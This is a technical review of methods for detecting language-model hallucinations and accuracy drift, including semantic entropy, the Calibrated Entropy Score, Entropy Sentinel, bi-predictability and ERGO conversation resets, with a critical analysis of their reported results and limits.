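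Farquhar et al. (2024) exclude from confabulations the consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that training has rewarded. The AUROC of 0.790 counts these errors as misses, so it probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations alone. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

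"Confabulation" has since acquired a nearly opposite meaning, in a paper that Yarin Gal also co-wrote. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a wrong answer that stays wrong when the question is rephrased, the instructions are changed or the sampling is adjusted, and for which the model never expresses uncertainty. If any of these variations produces the correct answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion".

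The sotorasib error is a confabulation under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, but a semantic illusion under Kim and colleagues' because some samples are correct. Ten identical wrong answers that persist however the question is rephrased are a confabulation only under Kim and colleagues' definition. Both definitions apply when a model gives a different wrong answer every time. Kim and colleagues base their usage on the clinical term, which describes false accounts that fill gaps in a patient's memory. But Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 meaning remains in use, for example in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Below, "confabulation" has that 2024 meaning, and "persistent error" means what Kim and colleagues call a confabulation.

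### Agreement on a wrong answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model could answer correctly, rather than on questions where it had learned something false. They used Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. An error had to meet three conditions to count.

- **Knowledge.** The model answered the plain question correctly every time, both in repeated sampling and under greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token.
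- **Error.** The model answered wrongly under greedy decoding when the same question followed a short introduction. One introduction imitated a child with a school project, and the other described two students preparing for a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes.
- **Certainty.** The wrong answer scored above a certainty threshold. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the lead of that token over the second likeliest, and semantic entropy, where a low value counts as certain.

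The threshold was the value that separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers with the fewest mistakes. Using the natural proportions, with far more right answers than wrong ones, would have lowered the threshold and put more hallucinations above it.

Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were above the threshold, depending on the model, the introduction and the measure, so a detector at its most accurate setting would have missed them. All of these hallucinations were errors that a change of prompt caused on questions the model could otherwise answer. Simhi and colleagues left out questions on which a model had learned a wrong answer, so the range is not the share of confident errors among all hallucinations.

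These confident errors overlapped between the two introductions more than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27% when certainty was measured by first-token probability, compared with 4% for random selections of hallucinations of the same size. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the overlap was 17%, compared with 3%. Instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, appeared to make the problem worse. Under the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

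A model may answer a question correctly a few times by luck. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, therefore tested the knowledge labels independently with activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations as it generates text. Steering can bring out only information the model has stored, so it should help mainly on questions correctly labelled "known". It reduced hallucinations by up to 22% on known questions and by less than 8% on unknown ones. This supports the labels, although steering did not correct most errors on known questions. The rate of confident errors despite knowledge was 9% to 43%, close to the earlier range. Some methods that reduced hallucinations well on average did disproportionately badly on these cases.

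### Why a lower threshold does not help

When sampled answers agree on an error, semantic entropy is at its minimum, so the detector gives the error the same score as a correct unanimous answer. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and semantic entropy is zero for 9 of the 30 wrong answers and 56 of the 70 right ones. If an operator who wants the fewest errors shows users only the 65 answers with zero entropy, 14% of them will still be wrong, and no threshold can separate those nine errors from the 56 right answers. The AUROC in this example cannot exceed 0.82, even if entropy ranks all the other answers perfectly.

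Phillips and colleagues observed such a floor with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where none of their entropy-based scores could bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system declined nearly every question. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of each question to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Among answers with zero semantic entropy, the classifier often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. Combining it with entropy improved most results and lowered the floor, but training it required labelled answers.

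Unanimous answers are wrong much more often on some questions than on others. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that nearly half were wrong in some datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reported a score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers there were slightly more varied than right ones (average entropy of 0.115 versus 0.060 nats), but not by enough to detect them reliably.

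The sampling settings may explain part of that low score. *The Confidence Manifold* took five samples at a temperature of 0.7. If a model at temperature 1 gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, and the two differ in a single token, five samples at 0.7 all agree about 52% of the time. Ten samples at temperature 1, as Farquhar and colleagues recommend, all agree about 11% of the time. Some errors that looked unanimous would therefore show disagreement if the researchers took more samples.

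*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives an idea of how often sampled answers could disagree when a model hallucinates. It examined nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters at the point in each wrong answer where the model chose its content. The correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of hallucinations, depending on the model. A concept with a probability of 0.2 would appear at least once in ten samples about 89% of the time. In the other hallucinations, the correct concept was less likely, but samples could still disagree if the probability was spread across several wrong answers.

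Letting a model say "I don't know" changes which errors remain. Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions with up to 30 rephrasings each. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrong responses were persistent errors. Adding an instruction that invited the models to admit uncertainty reduced this to 4% and raised the share of questions on which a model expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Seven uncertainty-based detectors then missed, on average, half of the remaining persistent errors, up from about a third before. This average is not an estimate for semantic entropy, because some of the seven detectors read internal states and the miss rate varied greatly between detectors.

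A refusal can also have low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with about the same low entropy as a confident correct answer. If an update makes a model decline questions it used to answer with varied guesses, average entropy falls, as it would if the model began repeating a single wrong answer to each question.

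### Varied answers that are all acceptable

Semantic entropy also raises false alarms. If ten people ask a model to name a city in France and it answers Paris five times, Lyon three times and Marseille twice, semantic entropy is 1.03 nats, the same as for the three conflicting dates, although every answer is correct.

Researchers distinguish uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge (epistemic) from variation inherent in the question or the data (aleatoric). Farquhar and colleagues state that their measure, semantic entropy, does not separate the two. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), questions with several correct answers raised the uncertainty scores of correct responses, which then overlapped more with those of incorrect ones. In a monitor that averages semantic entropy over all traffic, a shift towards open questions would look like a rise in confabulation.

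The evidence suggests that high entropy is more typical of questions that allow many answers than of ambiguous ones. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that when a question is underspecified, models often answer according to a single interpretation, so the samples agree and uncertainty scores are lower than for incorrect answers. If a user asks when "the war" ended and the model always gives the date for the Second World War, semantic entropy is near zero even if the user meant another war.

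Acceptable answers can also differ in their level of detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Farquhar and colleagues' procedure put these into separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the general problem. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the reverse, so a test for two-way implication puts two compatible answers into separate groups. The paper proposes using the logical relations between answers instead of only testing whether they are equivalent.

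Better grouping would fix the BSkyB case but not the French cities, which are different answers. To recognise those differences as harmless, a detector needs information about the question. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal of a question's ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty, but its models need training questions labelled for ambiguity.

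### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Semantic entropy requires ten answers and a series of comparisons per question. Villani and colleagues' Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) uses only the token entropies of a single answer. The simplest score would be their mean, but averaging can hide a short burst of uncertainty. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* found that in a typical answer from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, token entropy was near zero at most positions and spiked sharply at the few tokens that determined the content. CES therefore combines the mean with the maximum.

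Calibration comes first. The model answers a set of questions with known answers, and another language model, acting as judge, compares each response with the known answer. Villani and colleagues discard the responses that the judge marks wrong and pool the token entropies of the rest. As in POEM, F(z) is the share of these entropies at or below z. For a new answer, the score is

CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)).

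Two ten-token answers can receive different scores even when a detector based on mean entropy would treat them alike. In one, every token has an entropy of 0.20 nats. In the other, nine tokens have 0.05 and one has 1.55, so the mean is also 0.20. If 75% of the calibration entropies are at or below 0.20 and 98% are at or below 1.55, the first answer scores √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.75 and the second scores √(0.75 × 0.98) = 0.86.

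Villani and colleagues ran 80 experiments using ten models and eight question sets, with up to 500 answers in each. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models on six of the question sets. Each figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.02 to 0.06.

| Questions | Llama 3 8B: semantic entropy (counted) | Llama 3 8B: mean token entropy | Llama 3 8B: CES | GPT-4o-mini: semantic entropy (counted) | GPT-4o-mini: mean token entropy | GPT-4o-mini: CES |
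|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.580 | 0.622 | 0.636 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.561 | 0.574 | 0.568 | 0.672 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 0.667 | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.748 | 0.744 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.581 | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.636 | 0.690 | 0.698 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.798 | 0.781 | 0.792 | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.589 | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.554 | 0.682 | 0.669 |

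On Llama 3 8B, one answer was about as informative as ten, except on GSM8K, where it was clearly more informative. On GPT-4o-mini, the single-answer scores were higher on all six sets. Villani and colleagues correctly report that CES had the highest median AUROC of the single-answer methods over all 80 experiments, but at 0.653 it barely beat mean token entropy and perplexity, both at 0.652.

The distributions of token entropies for right and wrong answers differed in shape as well as in mean. After Villani and colleagues subtracted each group's mean, the difference was statistically significant in all 80 experiments. But the effect was small. Before the subtraction, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was typically 10 percentage points. An answer's maximum token entropy also depends on its length. If token entropies were independent, F(maximum entropy) would average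 0.91 for a correct answer of 10 tokens and 0.99 for one of 100, so long answers score higher without being less accurate.

Villani and colleagues also prove that the false positive rate falls exponentially as answers get longer, but their bound is too loose to be very useful for short answers. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens and a threshold equivalent to a mean entropy 0.2 nats above that of correct answers, the bound drops below 5% only after about 5,200 tokens. Computing entropy over only the 20 most likely tokens reduces the required length to about 340 tokens, but the answers in the experiments had at most 256. The actual false positive rate may be much lower than the bound.

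### What the calibration labels add

The judge's labels record whether each calibration answer matches the known one, which entropy does not measure. Surprisingly, this information made no difference to the ranking. When Villani and colleagues built F from all the calibration answers, right and wrong, the median AUROC was again 0.653, even though they used the same answers for calibration and testing, which could have favoured the labelled version.

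Most of this follows from the formula, because F never decreases. If one answer has both a higher mean and a higher maximum than another, its score is at least as high under any calibration set. Changing the set can reverse the order only when one answer has the higher mean and the other has the higher maximum.

The labels matter more for interpreting a score. Without them, a CES of 0.86 means only that the answer's token entropies are high by the model's usual standard. Villani and colleagues say scores can be compared across models and tasks without a new threshold, but error rates ranged from 4% to 78% across the experiments, so the precision of any one threshold would vary widely.

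The labels also cannot expose a confident error in a new answer. They affect only F, and the new answer's score still depends entirely on its own token entropies. A wrong answer with token entropies as low as a correct answer's therefore gets an equally low score. Villani and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that CES loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which include many replies that give only a name or a date.

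## Estimating accuracy across subjects from the entropy of answers

An entropy score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones may still help an operator compare how often a model is right in different subjects, such as chemistry and algebra, though it is little help in deciding whether to trust a single reply. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) developed Entropy Sentinel to make such comparisons. It estimates a model's accuracy on a subject from the log probabilities of the model's answers, and it needs known correct answers only for the subjects used to train the estimator.

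### From log probabilities to an estimate

1. At each position in an answer, record the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and calculate token entropy from them.
2. Reduce the answer to 17 statistics. Ten describe how its token entropies are distributed: the mean, standard deviation and maximum, five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th, and two measures of the distribution's shape (skewness and kurtosis). Another is the sum of the entropies. The other six come from the probabilities of the tokens that the software drew, and include perplexity and the lowest probability.
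3. Train a classifier on answers labelled right or wrong, so that it predicts from these statistics the probability that an answer is right.
4. For a new subject, average the predicted probabilities over all the answers. This average is the estimated accuracy.

If a five-token answer has entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6 nats, the sum is 2.0, the mean 0.4, the median 0.1 and the maximum 1.6. The one uncertain token alone determines the maximum but doesn't affect the median. Some of the 17 statistics are redundant. For example, perplexity adds no information beyond the average surprise, which is also on the list.

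Using only 20 tokens per position made little difference. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recalculated the statistics for one model, Phi-3.5-mini, from its full vocabulary, the AUROC of each statistic typically changed by about 0.002.

### Ten subjects and nine models

The main experiments used ten benchmarks in science and mathematics, from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench), and nine open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, labelled each final answer by comparing it with the reference answer. In a manual check of 1,000 labels, 99% agreed with human judgement.

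Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained the classifier on every group of one to four benchmarks, 385 groups per model, and tested it on the benchmarks left out. They also varied the type of classifier, the statistics it used and two training options, which gave more than 160,000 configurations in total.

The table gives the typical error of the estimate in percentage points (the median, over training groups, of the average absolute error). The last two columns refer to a separate experiment on everyday requests, described below.

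| Model | Error, one training subject | Error, four training subjects | Everyday requests: correlation with judge's scores | Everyday requests: AUROC for the four worst categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 11 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 12 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
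| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 24 | 9 | −0.22 | 0.25 |

With one training subject, the estimates are too rough for most purposes. With four, the error falls to 12 points or less for seven of the models but stays at 16 for Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B.

The choice of training subjects mattered more than their number. Training on GSM8K and OlympiadBench together gave a typical error of 8.7 points across the nine models, almost the same as the best group of four subjects (8.6). The worst group of four, all difficult, gave 19.1. Hard questions produce few confident, correct answers, so a classifier trained only on them misjudges easy subjects. On the best training groups, the models got roughly 40% to 65% of the answers right.

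The type of classifier mattered much less, and a simpler method did better overall. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), originally for image and text classifiers. If a model gets 70% of the labelled answers right, ATC sets a confidence threshold that 70% of the labelled answers pass. The estimated accuracy on a new subject is the share of its answers that pass the same threshold. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro applied ATC to each of their statistics separately. With maximum token entropy, the typical error over all training groups was 8 points, compared with 13 for the standard version of their own classifier. Their classifier matched ATC on some selections of training subjects and, unlike ATC, can learn from graded scores as well as from right-or-wrong labels.

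### How well the estimates rank subjects

An operator who only wants to find the weakest subject needs estimates that rank the subjects correctly, even if they don't match the true accuracies. The median Pearson correlation between estimated and true accuracy was about 0.94, and it hardly changed with the type of classifier or the choice of statistics. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it can be high even when every estimate is 15 points too high.

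Each correlation is based on only six to nine held-out benchmarks, which differ widely in difficulty. The models averaged 11% on LiveMathBench, while GSM8K is easy for most of them. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studied such rankings for text classifiers in 15 domains and found them more reliable when the true differences in accuracy were larger. So a correlation of 0.94 on these benchmarks is weak evidence that Entropy Sentinel could rank ten categories of customer questions by accuracy if all ten accuracies lie between 80% and 90%.

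### Why an average can be right when individual predictions are poor

Suppose a classifier gives every answer on a subject a 60% probability of being right, and 60% of them are right. Its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score, but its estimate of the subject's accuracy is exact.

Real predictions vary more than this, but the estimate is still accurate if predictions that are too high balance those that are too low. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found almost no relation between the classifier's ability to separate right from wrong answers and its error in estimating accuracy on whole subjects. In two sets of experiments, that ability accounted for 0.5% and 10% of the variation in the error, and some estimates were good even though separation was close to chance.

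Collecting more answers reduces only the random part of the error. If true accuracy is 60%, the share of right answers will typically differ from it by about 2.4 points in a sample of 400 and by about 0.5 points in a sample of 10,000. If the classifier overestimates accuracy on a subject by 15 points on average, that bias will be the same with 10,000 answers as with 400.

### When the learned relation fails

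The classifier assumes that answers with similar entropy statistics are equally likely to be right on every subject. For example, a simplified version might sort answers only into low-entropy and high-entropy. If 90% of the low-entropy answers and 40% of the high-entropy answers in its training data were right, it would apply those rates to every subject.

| Case | Share of answers with low entropy | Low-entropy answers that are right | High-entropy answers that are right | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
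|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training subject | 60% | 90% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Harder subject, same relation | 30% | 90% | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Harder subject, different relation | 30% | 60% | 40% | 55% | 46% |
| Training subject after a model update | 80% | 75% | 30% | 80% | 66% |

For the first harder subject, the estimate falls by exactly as much as accuracy. The second has more confident errors, which the classifier scores as probably right, so the estimate is nine points too high. After the update, the estimate rises by ten points while accuracy falls by four. This is worse for an operator, because an alarm triggered by a drop in the estimate would not go off.

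The published results suggest that the relation varies between models. For Qwen3 4B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest surprise at any token was higher in wrong answers than in right ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. For Ministral 3 3B on the same problems, the AUROC was 0.37, so wrong answers tended to have the lower maximum. A rule learned from one of these models would be worse than chance on the other. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a separate classifier for each model.

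Other researchers have seen similar failures between subjects with probes, which are small classifiers that usually read a model's internal state. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that simple probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in roughly opposite orders. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes carried over fairly well to new datasets within a domain, but not consistently between domains such as factual knowledge and mathematics. These probes don't use the same inputs as Entropy Sentinel, so the evidence is indirect. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) is closer to Entropy Sentinel because one version of its method starts from token probabilities. That version was well calibrated on familiar data, but when moved between mathematics datasets it did worse than the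 raw probabilities it was meant to improve.

Updates can also change the relation. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models. The model became more confident in its answers, and the gap in average probability between right and wrong answers narrowed. As in the last row of the table, confidence rises and becomes less informative about accuracy, although here accuracy need not fall. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a model's confidence should match its accuracy, but the argument applies to models trained only to predict text and gives no reason to expect a match after reinforcement learning. A classifier can learn a mismatch from labelled answers, but the next round of training may produce a different one.

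### Everyday requests and a judge's scores

Requests for creative writing or advice have no reference answer, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used scores from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.4 mini in place of labels when they tested the method on WildBench, a collection of real user requests in 11 categories. They trained on ten categories, predicted the average score of the eleventh, and repeated this with each category left out in turn.

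The last two columns of the first table show the results. For Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models, the predictions followed the judge's scores closely. For the other five, the correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but eleven categories are too few to rule one out. The 95% interval for GPT-OSS 20B, for example, runs from −0.09 to 0.86. Small errors on science and mathematics did not reliably predict success on WildBench. With four training subjects, Ministral 3 3B had one of the smallest errors on science and mathematics, but its predictions tended to rank the WildBench categories in the wrong order. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain why.

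The most useful statistics also changed. In science and mathematics, the sum of token entropies was among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. On WildBench, its correlation with the judge's scores for Phi-3.5-mini was only 0.14, compared with 0.91 for mean entropy. Taken at face value, the positive sign means that categories with higher mean entropy received better scores, the opposite of what one would expect in mathematics. The judge may have scored open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable, more highly than code or calculations. A classifier trained on mathematics to treat high entropy as a sign of error could rank these categories in reverse order.

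Even a close match shows only agreement with GPT-5.4 mini's scores. A judge's provider can also change the model, which matters when an operator collects new scores to check or retrain the classifier. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled answers and having the judge rescore them periodically. Because the answers never change, a shift in their scores points to a change in the judge.

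### What a falling estimate tells an operator

A falling estimate for one subject means that its answers have become more like those that were wrong in the training data, so that subject is a sensible place to start checking. The operator can have people grade 100 recent answers, which estimates the true accuracy with a standard error of about five percentage points. That is enough to confirm a fall of 20 points but not one of five.

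Accuracy may not have fallen, since drift does not always mean worse performance, as the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) also notes. With Entropy Sentinel, one harmless cause of drift is a change in answer length. On MATH, the mean token entropy of Gemma 3 12B barely separated right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.55), while the sum reached 0.89. The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, so much of its advantage must come from length, presumably because the model writes more when it struggles. If the operator then adds "explain every step" to the instructions and answers grow from 200 to 400 tokens at a mean of 0.2 nats per token, the sum doubles from 40 to 80 nats. The accuracy estimate may fall even though the final answers are the same. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that changes to instructions or formatting can have this effect,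 and recommend retraining the classifier whenever the setup changes.

Even if the graded answers confirm that accuracy fell, the estimate does not show why. Users may have begun to ask harder questions, or the provider may have replaced the model with a worse one, and either change could produce the same 17 statistics. The experiments compared different subjects under fixed models, so they do not show how the method would behave as the questions or the model change over time. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises accuracy estimators more broadly for taking all their evidence from the model under test, whose predictions may become biased when the data change. It proposes comparing that model with a second, more general one, which takes more computation than reading log probabilities that the first model already returns.

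## Long conversations: contradictions, changes of topic and repetition

Entropy Sentinel scores each answer separately, but in a long conversation an early misunderstanding can distort every later reply. Some researchers therefore follow a conversation from turn to turn. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) proposes bi-predictability, a measure of how strongly the prompts and replies in a conversation depend on one another.

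### Nine detections out of nine

Bi-predictability (P) treats each turn as three pieces of text: the conversation so far (S), the model's reply (A) and the prompt that comes next (S′). The formula is

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

where MI, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the conversation and the reply reduces the entropy of the next prompt. Suppose the three entropies are 8, 7 and 6 bits, and the first two texts reduce the uncertainty about the next prompt from 6 bits to 2. P is then 4/21, or 0.19. If the next prompt has less to do with what came before, so that 5 bits of uncertainty remain, P is only 0.05. It can never exceed one half. Hafez and colleagues calculate it from token counts, so they need neither logprobs nor correct answers.

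In the experiment, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played a student in conversations of 85 to 200 turns, with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini as the teacher. The researchers left some conversations undisturbed. In others they waited 30 turns and then inserted contradictions, changes of topic or non-sequiturs at fixed positions. P and its related measures detected the disruption in 9 of 9 trials "per condition". A condition appears to be one of two sampling settings, in which case the nine trials are one conversation for each combination of the three teachers and three types of disruption.

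A detector can catch nine disruptions out of nine even if its true detection rate is well below 100%. One with a 66% rate would catch all nine about 2.5% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from 66% to 100%. For a single kind of disruption there would be only three trials per setting, and the interval would run from 29% to 100%.

Hafez and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for the undisturbed conversations, and a monitor that raised an alarm at every turn would also score nine out of nine. The abstract of a follow-up paper, *Bi-Predictability*, which appears to describe the same experiments, also reports 100% sensitivity without a false alarm rate. Thresholds also need a steady baseline, and many real conversations end before the thirtieth turn. In a related test on a simulated running robot, Hafez and colleagues excluded runs with unstable baselines from the detection rates.

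### A contradiction and a new topic look alike

The signature was the same for all three kinds of disruption. P usually dropped sharply, or occasionally jumped, while backward uncertainty rose. Backward uncertainty is the entropy that remains in the conversation and reply once one knows the next prompt. Hafez and colleagues also calculate forward uncertainty, the entropy that remains in the next prompt once one knows the conversation and reply, and they use the difference between the two to locate where predictability was lost. But mutual information reduces both by the same amount, so it cancels out:

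forward − backward = H(S′) − H(S, A)

The difference therefore depends on how varied the texts are, not on whether the new prompt is related to the old ones. In the example above, forward uncertainty rises from 2 bits to 5 and backward uncertainty also rises by 3 bits, so the difference between them stays the same. Hafez and colleagues report no test of whether their measures can tell a contradiction from a change of topic, and the signature they describe gives little reason to expect that they can.

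Users often change the subject, and because the next prompt is part of the formula for P, an unrelated prompt can lower P even if the model then answers it perfectly. P was significantly correlated with a measure of textual similarity in 29 of 34 test combinations, but with another model's quality scores in only 15. *Bi-Predictability* interprets this gap as evidence of "silent uncoupling", in which replies remain good while the interaction degrades, but a harmless change of topic would produce the same pattern.

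Contradictions may be harder to detect than new topics. Adding "not" to an earlier statement reverses its meaning but barely changes the token counts, so the perfect score for contradictions probably depends on how Hafez and colleagues worded them.

### Starting afresh when entropy jumps

Token entropy describes the model's side of the conversation. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) uses a jump in token entropy to decide when to restart a conversation. It builds on work by Laban and colleagues, who split tasks into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Models performed 39% worse on average than when given the whole task at once. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) found the problem in newer models too, including GPT-5.2.

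ERGO works as follows.

1. Average the token entropies of each reply.
2. Subtract the previous reply's average.
3. If the rise exceeds a threshold, ask the model to rewrite all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
4. Give that prompt to a new instance of the model with no other history, and continue from its reply.

With a threshold of 0.03 nats, a jump from 0.30 to 0.36 between one reply and the next triggers a reset, but a climb to 0.36 through 0.32 and 0.34 does not. This is because the rule compares only neighbouring replies and, unlike CUSUM, keeps no running total.

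Khalid and colleagues set each model's threshold using about 80 pieces of mathematics problems. If a model solves about 90% of such problems in a single turn, its threshold is the 90th percentile of its entropy rises. Stronger models therefore reset less often partly by design.

They tested five models on code, database queries, function calls, table captions, and mathematics. The table gives average scores out of 100 over the five tasks. The last column gives resets per 100 questions, calculated from the reported reset frequencies and their figure of about six pieces per question.

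| Model | Whole task at once | Piece by piece | Piece by piece with ERGO | Gain from ERGO | Resets per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 51 | 74 | 23 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 56 | 77 | 21 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 44 | 72 | 28 | 21 |
| Phi-4 | 65 | 36 | 59 | 23 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 29 | 51 | 22 | 120 |

The gains are large, but they are nearly the same for a model that reset 12 times per 100 questions as for one that reset 120 times. Even if every GPT-4o reset had turned a failure into a success, that would account for only about 12 of the 23 points gained. Resets could have been far more frequent on one task than the average shows. Khalid and colleagues also took the piece-by-piece scores from Laban and colleagues instead of running that condition themselves. Any other difference between the two sets of runs therefore counts as a gain from ERGO, which could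 also explain the remaining points.

### Trigger or rewrite

Khalid and colleagues tested the entropy trigger against resets at random times and resets after every fifth piece. They used only Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 questions per task. On database queries, the entropy trigger gained 40 points with 96 resets, while the fixed schedule gained 26 points with 44. The entropy trigger may have done better only because it reset more than twice as often. The function-call task is better evidence for the timing, because the entropy trigger used the fewest resets and gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the fixed schedule and 4.5 for random resets. But a score from 50 questions can have a standard error of seven points (somewhat less with repeated runs), so these differences could easily be due to chance.

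On both tasks, the fixed schedule achieved about two thirds of the entropy trigger's gain without measuring entropy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting the context, and the trigger may add some more.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a later paper, supports this. It introduces AC3, a method in which a separate model derives a specification of what the user wants from the user's messages alone, then checks the assistant's earlier replies against it. If the separate model finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the specification and the work it judged correct. The paper compares AC3 with ERGO and with deleting all the assistant's earlier replies. The figures are percentages of correct answers from GPT-5-mini.

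| Context for the final reply | Mathematics | Code | Database queries | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 60 | 16 | 4 | 35 |
| User's messages only | 85 | 74 | 32 | 83 |
| ERGO | 80 | 44 | 12 | 44–52 |
| AC3, default version | 80 | 64 | 39 | 61 |

Deleting the replies without any trigger beat ERGO on all four tasks. The comparison used only about 20 to 25 questions per task, mostly ones that GPT-5-mini had failed, and a rival method's developers ran it. AC3's trigger also contributes little here, because it flagged a problem on 94% to 99% of the turns it examined.

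The source of the rewritten context matters more. On a full set of 107 database questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56% with the whole conversation and 76% after an AC3 rewrite. It scored between 48% and 53% with faithful model-written summaries of the conversation, which included the earlier replies and preserved the model's early misunderstandings.

Deleting the model's replies works in these tests because the user's messages contain the entire task. Deleting them reduced the success rate from 68–79% to zero for all three models in the main comparison in a simulation of telephone support, where the results of diagnostic checks appear only in the model's turns. AC3 avoided that drop but did not improve on keeping the full conversation. ERGO's rewrite also uses only the user's messages, and Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that it may discard important context.

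Each of their conversations also contained only one task, so they never tested how a change of topic affects the trigger. If a user asks for a calculation and then for a poem, entropy will probably rise because many next words are acceptable at most points in a poem. ERGO could then merge the two requests into one prompt even though nothing had gone wrong.

### Repetition lowers entropy

A conversation can also fall into a repetition loop, which lowers entropy because the model produces the same word or passage over and over. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability of a repeated token rises almost every time it recurs. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that ten repeats of a sentence made it significantly more likely in every model tested, and that a single repeated token is enough to start the effect. According to *Repetitions are not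 all alike* (2025), a loop tends to persist once it has begun, especially under greedy decoding.

Suppose a model can either repeat a word or choose one of ten others that share the remaining probability equally. Token entropy is 1.84 nats when the repeat has a probability of 0.5, 0.56 nats at 0.9 and 0.08 nats at 0.99. ERGO would record a fall while the loop forms and almost no change afterwards, so it would not reset the conversation. A CUSUM that adds up only rises in entropy would return to zero.

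Entropy can rise briefly before a model falls into a repetition loop, because a word that starts out unlikely becomes about as likely as other words before it dominates. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, observed this sequence on trick questions, where uncertainty grew and then collapsed into a loop. A monitor that flags rises in entropy might catch the early phase, but not the loop itself.

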